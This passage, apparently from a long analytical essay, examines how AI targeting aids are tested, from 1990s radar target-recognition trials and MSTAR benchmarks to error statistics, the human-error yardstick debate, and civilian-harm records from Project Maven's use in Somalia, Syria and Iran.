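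Nearly all the separation of military vehicles from other man-made objects happens in the third stage. Novak and colleagues report its results in a confusion matrix, a table of how the software labeled each kind of object. The vehicles in this test were camouflaged.

| True object | Called a tank | Called a personnel carrier | Called a howitzer | Called clutter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | 89% | 11% | 0% | 0% |
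| Personnel carrier | 0% | 96% | 0% | 4% |
| Howitzer | 0% | 13% | 71% | 16% |
| Clutter that passed the first two stages | 0% | 14% | 0% | 86% |

The errors in this table have very different legal consequences. If the software mistakes an enemy tank for a personnel carrier, the target is still lawful. Mistaking a building for a personnel carrier is the kind of error the rule of distinction is meant to prevent, and it appears only in the bottom row. That row also has the least evidence behind it. Three false alarms per square kilometre over 5 square kilometres of test ground is about 15 objects, so the 14% probably represents two of them.

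### SAIP and an unfamiliar vehicle

Later in the 1990s, the laboratory contributed the recognition software to SAIP (Semi-Automated IMINT Processing, where IMINT means image intelligence). SAIP, a project of the US defence research agency DARPA, marked possible targets in radar images for human analysts to check. Seven analysts and a supervisor typically took about 30 minutes to produce a target report. According to *The Automatic Target-Recognition System in SAIP* (Novak, Owirka and colleagues, 1997), two analysts and a supervisor could do it with SAIP in five minutes, a sixteenth of the staff time.

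The tests in that article measured the algorithms without the analysts, so they don't show how often human review would catch errors. The images showed 18 vehicles parked at an arsenal in Alabama in 1995. The developers trained the software on ten of them and tested it on the other eight. Six of the eight were other vehicles of types in the training set (the BMP-2, the M2 and the T-72). The remaining two, a HMMWV (a light utility vehicle) and an M35 truck, were what testers call "confusers", objects the software had never seen and should have called "unknown".

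The finest images had a resolution of 0.3 metres. The testers then repeated the test with coarser images.

| Resolution | Overall accuracy | Targets given the right type | HMMWV images taken for a target | M35 images taken for a target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m | 93.9% | 96% | 23% | 2% |
| 0.5 m | 84.1% | 92% | 75% | 5% |
| 1.0 m | 45.4% | 47% | 91% | 31% |

Between 0.3 and 0.5 metres, the software became only slightly worse at naming real targets, but the share of HMMWV images it mistook for targets rose from a quarter to three quarters. It usually mistook the HMMWV for an armoured personnel carrier. Overall accuracy fell by only ten points because the HMMWV supplied about an eighth of the test images. If the testers had chosen only the truck as a confuser, the software would have looked safe at 0.5 metres. Both vehicles are military. A van or a pickup seems at least as likely as an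 army truck to be mistaken for a target, but the test contained none.

Lincoln Laboratory's main remedy for coarse images was to sharpen them computationally. This raised overall accuracy at 1.0 metre from 45.4% to 73.4%, but the software still wrongly classified the HMMWV as a target in 62% of the images of it.

Novak, Owirka and colleagues also ran the stages together on 1,528 target images and 30 square kilometres of terrain, using sharpened 1-metre images. The prescreener found 95% of the targets and raised 905 false alarms. Texture tests removed 875 of the false alarms, and the last stage cut the remaining 30 to three, or 0.1 per square kilometre. The full system still found 80% of the targets.

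Even this low rate would produce many false alarms over a large area. According to the article, the Global Hawk drone was expected to photograph 140,000 square kilometres a day at this resolution, which would mean 14,000 false alarms a day. If an analyst needed one minute for each, reviewing a day's false alarms would take 29 eight-hour shifts. The estimate is also imprecise because the rate is based on only three false alarms, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 3,000 to 41,000 a day.

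The testers also left the HMMWV and the M35 out of this calculation. Their last-stage classifier had classified the HMMWV as a target in 110 of 194 images. Suppose a drone searches 500 square kilometres containing 200 civilian vehicles that closely resemble a HMMWV on radar, and the earlier stages pass nine in ten of them, as they did with real targets. The terrain would produce about 50 false alarms and the vehicles about 100 more, so a false-alarm density measured in empty countryside is of very little use for predicting false alarms on a road with traffic.

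### Standard and extended operating conditions

The SAIP images came from MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), a larger programme of DARPA and the US Air Force. Its evaluators separated two kinds of test, using terms that are still standard in the field. *Automatic Target Recognition in Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (El-Darymli, Gill and colleagues, 2016) defines standard operating conditions as those the same as, or very close to, the conditions in which developers collected the training data, and extended operating conditions as those that differ from the training conditions. According to the paper, standard conditions will not often persist in the real world.

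In the public MSTAR data, the standard test conditions are very close to the training conditions. The radar looked down at 17 degrees for the training images and 15 degrees for the test images. According to *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (2023), the serial numbers and configurations in the test set also match those in the training set. So the standard test mostly measures whether software can recognise the same individual vehicles from an angle two degrees lower. The extended tests change the angle much more, use a different version of the vehicle, or turn its turret.

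Changes of this kind alter radar images far more than photographs. In the Lincoln Laboratory report *ATR Performance Modeling and Estimation*, Dudgeon (1998) explains that radio waves reflected from neighbouring surfaces interfere and leave a pattern of bright and dark specks over the image. Turning the vehicle by a few degrees hardly changes its outline but produces a new pattern. Open hatches, toolboxes, shovels and towing cables change the image too. El-Darymli and colleagues warn that a target in one set of conditions may even resemble a different type of target in another.

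The 1990s tests show how much a single change can cost.

| What changed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Camouflage over the vehicles (Lincoln Laboratory, 1993) | 100% detected | 70% detected |
| One radar channel instead of three, with camouflage (Lincoln Laboratory, 1993) | 70% detected | 24% detected |
| A T-72 with fuel drums instead of one without side skirts (SAIP) | 2% of images called "unknown" | 15% called "unknown" |
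| Eight vehicle types to choose from instead of three (US Army) | 71% named correctly | 29% named correctly |
| High clutter instead of low (US Army) | Highest detection rate | Up to 40% lower |

Some of these comparisons are rough. The 100% in the top row is not a test result, because it comes from the vehicles Novak and colleagues used to design the software. Different programs made the eight-type and three-type choices. But the radar-channel comparison is clean, because the researchers held the false-alarm density equal at every stage. Detection differed by 17 percentage points after the prescreener (82% against 65%) and by 46 at the end, because each stage lost more of the weaker images.

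Dudgeon argued that the "ATR problem" is a spectrum, from recognizing a known vehicle on plain ground to recognizing a varied set of half-hidden vehicles among many man-made objects. No single accuracy figure therefore describes a system. He also warned that running software over large data sets may give little insight into situations missing from the data.

One response is to predict how well software will do on a new image from properties of the image, such as contrast and clutter. Ralph, Eaton and colleagues (2007) tried this in *Evaluation Testbed for ATD Performance Prediction (ETAPP)*, using 80 infrared images and two programs, one that learned from examples and one that followed rules written by an expert. They checked how much of the variation in the programs' results these properties explained.

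For the program that learned from examples, image properties alone explained 54% of the variation in detection and 29% of the variation in false alarms. When the researchers added a measure of how far each image was from the training images, the figures rose to 80% and 72%, so distance from the training data was a large part of what made an image hard. The true figures are probably lower, because the researchers fitted the formulas to the same 80 images they used to measure the fit. The same approach explained only 23% of the variation in detection for the rule-based program.

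The two programs had very similar detection and false-alarm rates overall, but they failed on different images. An army that compared only those rates would have had no reason to prefer either program, although one might perform much better in a particular valley. Ralph and colleagues concluded that a single predictor is unlikely to work for every program.

### Neural networks on the same vehicles

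Since the mid-2010s, neural networks have correctly classified more than 99% of the images in MSTAR's standard test. That is real progress, but the test doesn't cover most of what an attacker needs to know.

Each image shows one vehicle in the centre, so the software does not have to find it. The software must choose from ten classes, which cover tanks, armoured vehicles, artillery, an air defence gun, a military truck and a bulldozer. A program that scored 100% might still call every civilian car a personnel carrier, because the test contains no civilian cars and has no "none of these" option.

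Software can also score well for the wrong reason. If most images of one tank show the same patch of ground, a network may learn to recognize the ground instead of the tank. That network would do well on test images from the same site but could fail on images of the tank elsewhere. *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* proposes a training method meant to reduce this problem.

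The extended tests remain in use because changed conditions still cause trouble. *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025) trains on images taken at 17 degrees and tests at 15, 30 and 45. It also tests with artificial noise, which it says easily affects such systems. It mainly addresses another weakness, wrong labels in the training data. An army that collects its own images in wartime will have many wrong labels because nobody can inspect the vehicles up close.

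A paper from 2025 still relies on images from the 1990s. New ones are hard to get because gathering military vehicles is expensive and armies keep most of their own data secret. The US Air Force has also released a set that pairs measured images from the MSTAR flights with computer-generated ones, to let developers test whether training on synthetic images works. The synthetic images add many more views of each vehicle, but the measured images come from the same flights.

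### Test data that developers have not seen

Ratches and colleagues wrote that evaluators need a sequestered data set, one that they keep from the developers. With the public MSTAR images, every developer has had the answers for decades. This can inflate scores even without cheating, because researchers try many designs and publish the one that does best on the test, and part of its lead is luck.

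Suppose 100 research groups each build a program that would be right 95% of the time on new images, and their programs' mistakes are unrelated. On a test with 70 independent trials, each program has a chance of 0.95⁷⁰, or about 2.8%, of a perfect score. About three groups will therefore report one, though their programs are no better than the rest. Real designs resemble each other, which weakens this effect but does not eliminate it. An army that chooses the top-scoring aid from a table of published results should expect it to do worse in use than in the table.

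Ross and Mossing (1999), who worked on the evaluation of MSTAR, reported that the programme improved understanding of independence in testing. The programme also developed ways to assess how well software performs in conditions outside its training data and as the number of target types grows. These assessments are more useful to a commander than an accuracy figure, though harder to advertise.

### Camouflage and decoys

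In war, the enemy deliberately changes conditions that vary in the standard and extended tests by accident or by the tester's choice. Dudgeon mentions nets that scatter radar waves, and notes that some differences in how crews equip their vehicles are meant to alter the radar image. An enemy who learns that an aid misses vehicles under a certain kind of net will use more of those nets, so a detection rate measured on last year's images will probably be too high.

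Decoys cause false alarms. An inflatable tank that reflects radar like a real one leads the aid to flag something of no military value. A strike on a decoy usually wastes a munition without harming civilians, unless the enemy has put the decoy beside a house. But testers who leave out decoys will overstate the aid's precision, and an attacker who relies on the inflated figure will accept more risk to bystanders than the real chance of hitting a tank justifies.

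Fighters can leave their phones at home or call fewer members of the group to hide from an aid that scores people. Suppose this lowers the average score of the fighters in the invented town from 3 to 2. With the threshold still at 2.9, the aid finds 18% of them instead of 54%, but flags the same 180 civilians. Precision falls from 90% to about 75%, although neither the civilians' behavior nor the software has changed.

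### What an error-free test can prove

Suppose testers run the town's aid on people they know to be civilians, and it flags none of them. The true false-positive rate could still be above zero, because the testers may have been lucky.

If the true rate is p, the chance of no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

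Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 300 trials without an error, testers can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. At the strict threshold, the aid in the town is supposed to flag 0.19% of civilians. To show with the same confidence that its rate is below this, the aid would have to assess about 1,600 civilians (3 ÷ 0.0019) without a false alarm.

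| False-positive rate to rule out | Where it comes from | Error-free trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | A typical advertised figure | 300 |
| 0.19% | The invented aid at a threshold of 2.9 | 1,600 |
| 0.03% | 99% precision in the town, with 90% of fighters found | 10,000 |
| 0.0009% | 50% precision for SKYNET, with 1,000 couriers | 330,000 |

An aid with a true rate of exactly 0.19% would pass the test in the second row only one time in twenty. Testers would normally see about three false alarms among the 1,600, which gives an upper bound of 7.75 ÷ n, or 0.48%. At that rate the aid would flag about 470 civilians in the town instead of 180, and only 78% of its flags would be correct. To show that the rate is at most a tenth higher than 0.19%, testers would need more than 150,000 known civilians, and only 97,000 live in the town.

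A manufacturer who promises a very low error rate should therefore be able to say how many known non-targets the test included.

### Many images of one vehicle

The n in the 3/n rule is the number of independent trials. If a radar images one parked truck from 255 angles, the 255 images are not independent, and no number of images of that truck will show how the software treats other trucks.

In the sharpest SAIP images, the software failed to identify five of the six vehicles of known types between 1% and 2% of the time, and the sixth, the T-72 with fuel drums, 15% of the time. With about 255 images of each vehicle, these rates would not differ by so much if the images were independent. The errors depend on the vehicle, and the test contained only six.

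Statisticians correct for this with a formula for the effective number of trials:

effective trials = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of images, m is the number of images per vehicle, and ρ measures how much the results for one vehicle resemble each other, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (identical). Based on the six error rates, ρ appears to be about 0.08, though six vehicles are too few to estimate it well. The divisor is then about 21, so the 1,528 images provide about as much information as 70 independent trials. If the software had recognised every image, the upper bound on its error rate would have been 0.2% based on 1,528 independent trials, but about 4% based on 70.

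There is even less evidence on confusers. The test had 499 images of them, all of one HMMWV and one truck. The error rate was 23% for the HMMWV and 2% for the truck, so the 12% average is no basis for predicting the error rate on a third vehicle.

The same applies to people. Suppose the testers in the town find their 1,600 civilians by checking 100 residents in each of 16 streets. Neighbours share shops, employers and relatives, so if the aid wrongly flags one resident, it is more likely to flag others in the same street. With a ρ of only 0.05, the 1,600 people provide about as much evidence as 270 independent trials. An error-free result then shows only that the false-positive rate is below 1.1%, rather than below 0.19%. At 1.1%, about 40% of the flags in the town would be wrong, instead of 10%. Checking fewer people per street in more streets would give better evidence for the same work.

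### From tanks to fighters

Much of this also applies to aids that score people, because it is about testing rather than radar. These might be the closest equivalents of the engineers' operating conditions.

| Testing vehicles | Testing an aid that scores people |
|---|---|
| A new viewing angle or radar | A different phone network or source of records |
| A tank with fuel drums | A fighter with an unusual role or routine |
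| A confuser outside the training set | A police officer, a docker or a journalist |
| Camouflage | A fighter who stops using his phone |
| Coarse resolution | Few records about each person |

The HMMWV result suggests that testers should focus on the civilians who most resemble fighters and report results for each such group separately. The resolution result suggests that when data become sparse, software may still recognise fighters fairly well but raise many more false alarms on civilians who resemble them.

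Testers of vehicle recognition know what each target is because they put it there themselves. For an aid that scores people, testers must rely on what an intelligence service believes, and the fighters the service has confirmed are probably the easiest to find. Suppose the 500 confirmed fighters in the town have an average score of 3.5 and the 2,500 hidden ones an average of 2.9. At a threshold of 2.9, a test on the confirmed fighters would give a detection rate of 73%, but the aid would find only half of the hidden ones.

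Engineers can also use physics to work out how a vehicle will look in conditions they have never recorded, and MSTAR took this approach. Keydel, Lee and Moore (1996), in *MSTAR extended operating conditions*, argued that software that predicts a target's appearance from a model can adjust to new situations without retraining, while software that relies on stored examples is limited to the situations in its database. No comparable theory predicts how a fighter's phone calls will change after his family flees, so an aid that scores people has to rely on its examples alone.

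The main difference between recognising tanks and identifying fighters is that a tank's shape is enough to recognise it as a target, while a fighter's role or conduct may leave no trace in the records. Dudgeon describes two kinds of target that look the same in a given sensor's data, and observes that developing a better algorithm to separate them would be fruitless. If separating them matters, the army needs another sensor. If a cook and a fighter live in the same barracks, phone the same people and keep the same hours, the army would need an informant, a captured document or a patrol to tell them apart.

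Software that looks for weapons in drone footage can be only partly tested. Testers can photograph people with and without rifles, in many places and kinds of light, and reliably measure how often the software is right about the rifle. But the test gives no error rate for judging whether a man holding a rifle is a fighter, a policeman or a farmer guarding his sheep.

An army that has checked 500 of a targeting aid's flags in each of three towns has good evidence about the aid's precision in those towns, but only three observations of how precision varies from one town to the next. Checking another 500 flags in the same places would narrow the margin of error there but would hardly help to predict the aid's precision in a fourth town. A few dozen checks in the fourth town would be more useful to the commander there.

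## Human error as the yardstick

Testing can measure an aid's error rate, but it cannot settle whether that rate is low enough. A popular answer is to compare the aid with the people who would otherwise do the work. If analysts wrongly list a civilian in one case out of ten and an aid does so in one out of twenty, the aid will save lives, and it would be strange to reject it for being imperfect.

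Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law in Copenhagen, has defended this yardstick at length. He writes about autonomous weapons, but most of his argument also applies to targeting aids.

### Heller's argument

In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2023) draws on decades of psychological research to argue that no soldier sees as accurately, reasons as calmly or controls fear and anger as well as critics of these weapons seem to assume. Exhaustion, noise and stress weaken these abilities further. The only proven way to correct many of soldiers' biases is to make them think slowly, which they can hardly do under fire.

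Heller also argues that distinction requires less insight into other minds than critics suppose. A soldier may strike anyone in enemy uniform, so he only has to recognise the uniform. Surrender likewise depends on whether a man raises his hands or waves a white flag, whatever he privately intends. A civilian who delivers ammunition to the front line loses protection because of the delivery. Heller concedes that some cases need more than recognition. In an example from Human Rights Watch, a frightened mother runs after two children playing near a soldier with toy guns. If the guns look real and she shouts nothing that makes the game clear, Heller thinks a person would be better than a machine at recognising it.

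Heller concludes that a state may use an autonomous weapon if the weapon can follow the law at least as well as human soldiers, and that people should make that judgement before the battle, when they have time to think. He calls this "meaningful human certification", a term from the engineer M.L. Cummings.

Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, adds two conditions that make the position more cautious than its critics sometimes allow. Machines must be compared with humans separately for each kind of combat, so they might pass soon at sea or in the air but not for decades, if ever, in a dense city. The state that wants to use the weapon always bears the burden of proof. Heller also treats whether targeting aids help or hamper their users as an empirical question, and argues that automation bias does harm only when the software's advice is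 wrong.

The moral argument for judging AI targeting aids against human error is hard to rebut. It would be odd to tell a civilian that he must run a higher risk of death so that a person rather than a program makes any mistakes. The difficulties lie in comparing human and machine error.

### What the comparison assumes

Nobody can say that an aid errs less than people without knowing how often people err. Bo points out that statistics on human targeting errors are lacking, and doubts that a meaningful comparison is possible without them. Heller replies that laboratory studies show how likely soldiers are to make mistakes, and that armies have extensive records of how accurately their soldiers shoot. But a laboratory error rate depends on the scenes the experimenters chose, and a shooting record measures whether the bullet hit the man the soldier aimed at, not whether he was the right man.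 The comparison requires the number of human mistakes and the total number of decisions, for the same kind of target.

Comparing human and machine error rates also requires errors that can be clearly attributed to one or the other. Bo argues that people and machines err together, since people choose and label the training data and the software then influences which targets people consider. *Machine Failing* (2024) gives older examples. In 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, and in 2003 Patriot air defence batteries in Iraq fired on friendly forces. In both cases, software choices made by procurement officials and contractors contributed to the accident, along with human error. If an army records such accidents as human error, it raises the human error rate and makes its next machine look better. Comparing a staff using the aid with the same staff working without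 it avoids this problem. Heller accepts that Bo is right to ask how machines perform alongside people, but notes that some states will use machines to replace people outright.

Bo's remaining objection is that distinction requires judgement about context as well as matching objects to classes. Heller asks in return why telling a pickup from a tank should take more than knowing what each looks like. He seems to be right about tanks, but Bo has the stronger argument about people without uniforms, because someone can be labelled correctly and still not be a lawful target, as with the cooks and clerks on the armed group's payroll. An analyst who saw only the payroll would do no better than the software, but he could notice that the payroll was not enough and look for other evidence.

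Even if all three assumptions held, matching human performance would not make an attack lawful. Attackers must do everything feasible, regardless of how well earlier staffs performed. Haque concluded that the coalition broke the rule of doubt when it destroyed the Razzo family's homes in Mosul, and relying on an aid that only matched that standard of work would repeat the violation. Human performance is more defensible as a minimum standard, since an army would struggle to justify replacing careful analysts with something worse.

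### How often people get it wrong

The best-known count of human error comes from the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal, who investigated over 100 coalition airstrikes in northern Iraq between April 2016 and June 2017. Haque reports in Just Security that they found one strike in five had killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged. The acknowledged rate was therefore at most about one strike in 155.

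The one-in-five figure covers some civilians who died because they were near a real target and many others who seem to have died because they were mistaken for fighters due to flawed or outdated intelligence, so it is not a misidentification rate. Estimates of how much of the harm began with misidentification differ widely.

| Campaign and evidence | Share due to misidentification | Share of what |
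|---|---|---|
| Iraq and Syria, the US military's own files | 4% | Cases of civilian harm that the military accepted as credible |
| Iraq and Syria, sites that reporters visited | 17% | Incidents, with nearly a third of the deaths and injuries |
| Afghanistan, analysis by CNA | About half | Civilian casualties that US forces caused |
| Afghanistan and Iraq, estimate by Gregory McNeal | 70% | Civilian deaths |

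The first two rows come from *“Mistakes” in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024), which used files that Khan obtained by suing the US government. The files cover more than 200 cases that the military accepted and about 1,100 that it rejected. The third row is from CNA (2018), a research organisation that works for the US military, and Heller cites the fourth.

These aren't error rates either, because they leave out the strikes that went as planned. Combining them with Khan and Gopal's work gives a rough idea of what the human rate might be.

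- If one strike in five kills civilians and 17% of those strikes are misidentifications, people strike the wrong target in about 3.4% of attacks.
- With half instead of 17%, the figure is 10%.
- With the official rate of harm and the military's own 4%, it is 0.026%, or one strike in about 3,900.

The estimates mix campaigns and cover only mistakes that killed or injured someone, so they would omit a strike on a misidentified empty house. They differ by a factor of almost 400. An aid whose proposed strikes were wrong 5% of the time would have half the human error rate on one estimate and about 200 times the human rate on another. An army could also make its aid look better without lying, by taking the human figure from independent investigators and the aid's figure from its own files.

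The files are unreliable in other ways. The military recorded killing or injuring children in 27% of the incidents it accepted, but the reporters found child victims in 62% of those they investigated on the ground.

The kind of mistake matters as much as the number, because an aid would catch some mistakes and not others. According to CNA, American forces in Afghanistan mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for men with weapons. In Ramadi in 2015, American forces watched someone drag an "unknown heavy object" into a building, and a later review concluded that the object was a person of small stature, probably a child. Recognition software might well have done better in both cases, and Heller has errors of this kind in mind.

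Other mistakes were errors of judgment more than of eyesight. In November 2016 a task force near Raqqa saw white bags in a compound, took them for explosives ingredients and struck a truck that drove out. The blast reflected off a nearby building and looked like a secondary explosion. The force treated this as proof of explosives and struck three buildings. The site was more likely a cotton gin. In Mosul the military took a hospital off its restricted list because it believed civilians had left. A week before the strike it saw images of children there, and it decided to attack at night to lower the risk. The strike killed at least four civilians.

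At the sites reporters visited, failure to detect civilians contributed to 37% of cases and nearly three quarters of the deaths and injuries. (An incident can have more than one cause.) CNA (2024) reviewed more than 2,000 cases of civilian harm from two decades and sorted the failures into four types, including breakdowns in communication, false assumptions and a poor understanding of the civilian surroundings. An aid that recognised rifles perfectly would not prevent most of these failures.

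### Project Maven in Somalia

Project Maven, a US military programme, has applied computer vision to footage from drones and other sensors since 2017. Google, its first technology partner, left in 2018 after protests, and Palantir took over. Maven has the longest field record of any AI targeting aid, but that record is limited.

*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), published by The Intercept with the monitoring group Airwars, examines US strikes in Somalia before and after Maven arrived there in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) summarises the counts.

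| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

About 35 of the 54 additional deaths reflect the larger number of strikes, because at the earlier toll of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The other 19 or so reflect a higher toll per strike.

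The higher toll could be due to chance. With so few strikes, a gap like the one between one in seven and one in five would appear roughly one time in four even if the true share of harmful strikes had not changed. Reliably detecting a rise of that size would take nearly 700 strikes in each period.

The larger problem is that the rules also changed. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities. According to The Intercept (2020), this removed the requirement of near certainty that a strike would not hurt non-combatants. Donald Bolduc, who then headed US special operations in Africa, told The Intercept that the burden of proof for who could be targeted "changed dramatically". The Nation's *Death From Above* adds that a target previously had to pose a threat to the United States, but afterwards anyone deemed a member of the armed group al-Shabaab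 could be targeted, with less vetting between agencies. Officers lower in the chain of command could also approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors.

The US widened the class of targets, lowered the certainty threshold and cut the checks, all within a year of installing the software. Any one of these changes would probably increase wrong strikes even without the software. The two-year comparison does not cleanly separate the software's effect from that of the looser rules, which were already in force for roughly the last eight months of the "before" period.

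Later years suggest that policy affects the number of strikes more than software does. *US Africa Command Says It Has Launched 68 Airstrikes in Somalia* (DeCamp, 2026) reports 124 strikes in 2025, after Trump had again lifted restrictions. That was more than the combined total under Presidents Bush, Obama and Biden, so strikes under Biden averaged fewer than 31 a year, although Maven already existed.

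Even the number of civilian deaths is disputed. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that US actions there have killed 91 to 167 civilians, of whom US forces have confirmed five. Experts warned The Intercept that, under looser standards, the military might count more dead civilians as combatants. Information about which strikes used Maven is classified, so nobody outside the military can compare strikes with and without it in the same months.

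Shabibi rightly concludes only that there is no evidence the software reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The figures don't show that it increased harm either. But Heller's own rule requires the state to prove its case, and the Somalia record contains nothing that would do so. When asked for comment, Palantir called Maven's technology critical to the protection of civilians.

### Maven's eyes and a soldier's

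Comparisons of recognition accuracy are narrower but more direct. In February 2024 the journalist Katrina Manson reported for Bloomberg that soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and below 30% in snow. Her 2026 book, *Project Maven*, describes the first models as less than 30% accurate in new terrain, and at times less than 10%.

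The soldiers did better than the software in these figures, which are old given how often developers retrain such software. The figures also do not show how often the soldiers or the software mistook a civilian lorry for a tank.

A strike in Syria shows the difference between recognising a vehicle and judging whether it is a lawful target. In October 2019, while US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the village of Barisha, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and tore off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who later said they were farm labourers driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

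If Barakat's account is right, a tester would record a correct detection of the vehicle, and perhaps a human error by the commander. Yet without the aid the men would probably have driven home, because nobody had seen them. This is the clearest case for Bo's view that errors do not divide neatly into human and machine. An aid can add wrong strikes without making any recognition errors if it finds more vehicles and leaves a commander to decide, in the middle of a raid, who is inside.

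### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US campaign against Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, cites UN and Iranian officials who say at least 168 people died, over 100 of them under 12.

Amnesty International analysed satellite images of the site. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval installation of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been inside its perimeter. A wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016. Amnesty called the strike unlawful.

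The images suggest that someone relied on a record made before the wall existed. This is an inference from the layout, which does not show who made the record or when anyone last checked it. If the inference is correct, the failure was one of precaution, since a recent satellite image would have shown the wall, which was at least ten years old.

Whether AI played a part is a separate question. The Maven Smart System was reportedly used in this campaign, which makes it possible that software played a role in this strike but doesn't establish it. A Ukrainian drone developer told Livingstone that the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare, but that is an opinion about the type of error.

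Outdated records led to deaths before armies had AI targeting aids. In March 2017, nine months before Maven reached Iraq and Syria, the coalition struck a supposed Islamic State headquarters in Tabqa, Syria, based on a single report that was almost six months old and about one minute of video. An analyst working from an old list could have made the Minab mistake without software. Software that ranked the same list could also have made it, but then the reviewers would have failed too.

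Deciding between these would require the target's file, to show when someone created the record, whether software proposed the site or moved it up the list, what images the reviewers saw, and how long they had. Until those facts are public, the strike shouldn't be counted as either a human or a machine error. It does show how much both people and machines depend on their data. If the site was recorded as a "naval compound", a better classifier relying on that record would not have helped, but one that compared the record with an image from the previous month might have saved the school.

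### A comparison that would settle the question

A fair test would give people and the aid the same possible targets and the same information, in cases where the testers know the truth. Testers could stage scenes with vehicles and volunteers, as the US Army did with its model landscape, or use past cases that independent investigators have resolved. The test must include civilians and fighters whom the aid did not flag.

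The test needs to cover analysts working without the aid, the aid alone, and analysts using the aid. An army will field the last of these, which may do worse than either of the others. Testers should compare false-positive rates at the same detection rate. They should also report results separately for each kind of combat, as Heller's own standard requires.

Testers should compare analysts and the aid using the same information. If analysts have drone footage and the aid has only phone records, the test cannot separate the effect of the footage from differences in skill. But an army that adopts the aid may stop collecting the footage, so testers should also run the comparison with the information each would have in practice.

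If people are wrong in 3.4% of strikes and the aid halves that rate, testers need about 1,350 independent decisions with the aid and as many without it to have a good chance of detecting the difference. A laboratory study could collect that many, but the Somalia record could not provide nearly enough.

Error rates alone would still not settle the comparison. Suppose analysts in the invented town, working by hand, list 300 people, 15% of them civilians, while the aid at the strict threshold lists its usual 1,800, 10% of them civilians. The aid has the lower error rate, but it lists 180 civilians instead of 45.

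Which figure matters depends on what the army would have done without the aid. If it would have continued by hand until it had found as many fighters as the aid does, it would have listed about 290 civilians, over 100 more than with the aid. If it would have stopped at 300 names, the aid adds 135 civilians to the list. Heller's argument works only in the first case. An army can give evidence of which case it is in, for example by showing how many people it struck before it had the aid and how many it planned to strike.

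Much of the comparison between targeting aids and human analysts could start with past strikes, if armies kept the records. According to the military's review of the strike on the Razzo homes, no video survived because of an equipment error. To prove its aid better than its analysts, a force would have to save the footage, log what the software proposed and what the reviewer decided, and let someone outside the chain of command find out who was in the targeted building.

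## Whether generative models can be characterised this way

Comparing an aid with human analysts requires counting the aid's mistakes. This is easy when the software sorts vehicles into ten types. A generative model is harder to score because it produces new text or images instead of choosing from a list. The generative models in targeting systems are mostly large language models such as Claude and ChatGPT, which write their answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

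### What ROC analysis takes for granted

To draw a ROC curve, testers need fixed categories, so that every case is either a target or not and the software classifies it as one or the other. They must be able to count the cases, because the number of non-targets is the denominator of the false-positive rate. They also need a score for each case to compare with a threshold. Finally, the test cases must be a sample from a population that someone can describe, such as the adults of the invented town. Otherwise, the rates apply only to the test.

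Older aids do not always meet these conditions either. When software searches a landscape, the non-targets cannot be counted, so engineers count false alarms per square kilometre. If a condition is not met, testers can often measure something else, though it may be less useful to a commander.

For a language model, it depends mostly on what the army asks it to do.

| | A closed question ("Is this vehicle military?") | A summary or a list of proposed targets | An agent that works in several steps |
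|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed categories | Yes | No | Only if it has to choose from a list of actions |
| Countable cases | Yes | The claims it makes, but not the false claims it could have made | Whole tasks, but not always single errors |
| A score | Yes, of uneven quality | Seldom | Seldom |
| A stated population | If testers sample the real work | If testers sample the real work | Only until the prompt, tools, data or model change |

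### What language models do in Maven

The best-documented case is the Maven Smart System, the Palantir platform that US forces used in the campaign against Iran. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how computer-vision models find vehicles in drone and satellite footage, while language models let staff ask questions in ordinary English about documents and detections. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer of Maven at the US agency for satellite intelligence, said that language models help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop courses of action, and can find patterns in thousands of detections. Staff can also build their own assistants and use a tool called Maven Logic to create language-model functions without writing code.

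According to *Testing the Limits* (Shoker and Dorsey, 2026), US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the Iran campaign, or about 340 a day. Nobody outside the military knows how many of those cases involved a language model.

The published evidence on how well this works mostly concerns speed. CSIS writes that the system can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but the gains it reports are in time and staff. One is an anonymous official's estimate that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. Shoker and Dorsey discuss a Defense Department claim that a map layer of the civilian surroundings, together with an AI assistant, cut the time needed to validate such information by 97% in an Army exercise. They point out that nobody has independently verified this, and that saving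 time does not show that the results are accurate. The centre that developed the tools shrank from roughly 40 people to nine during 2025.

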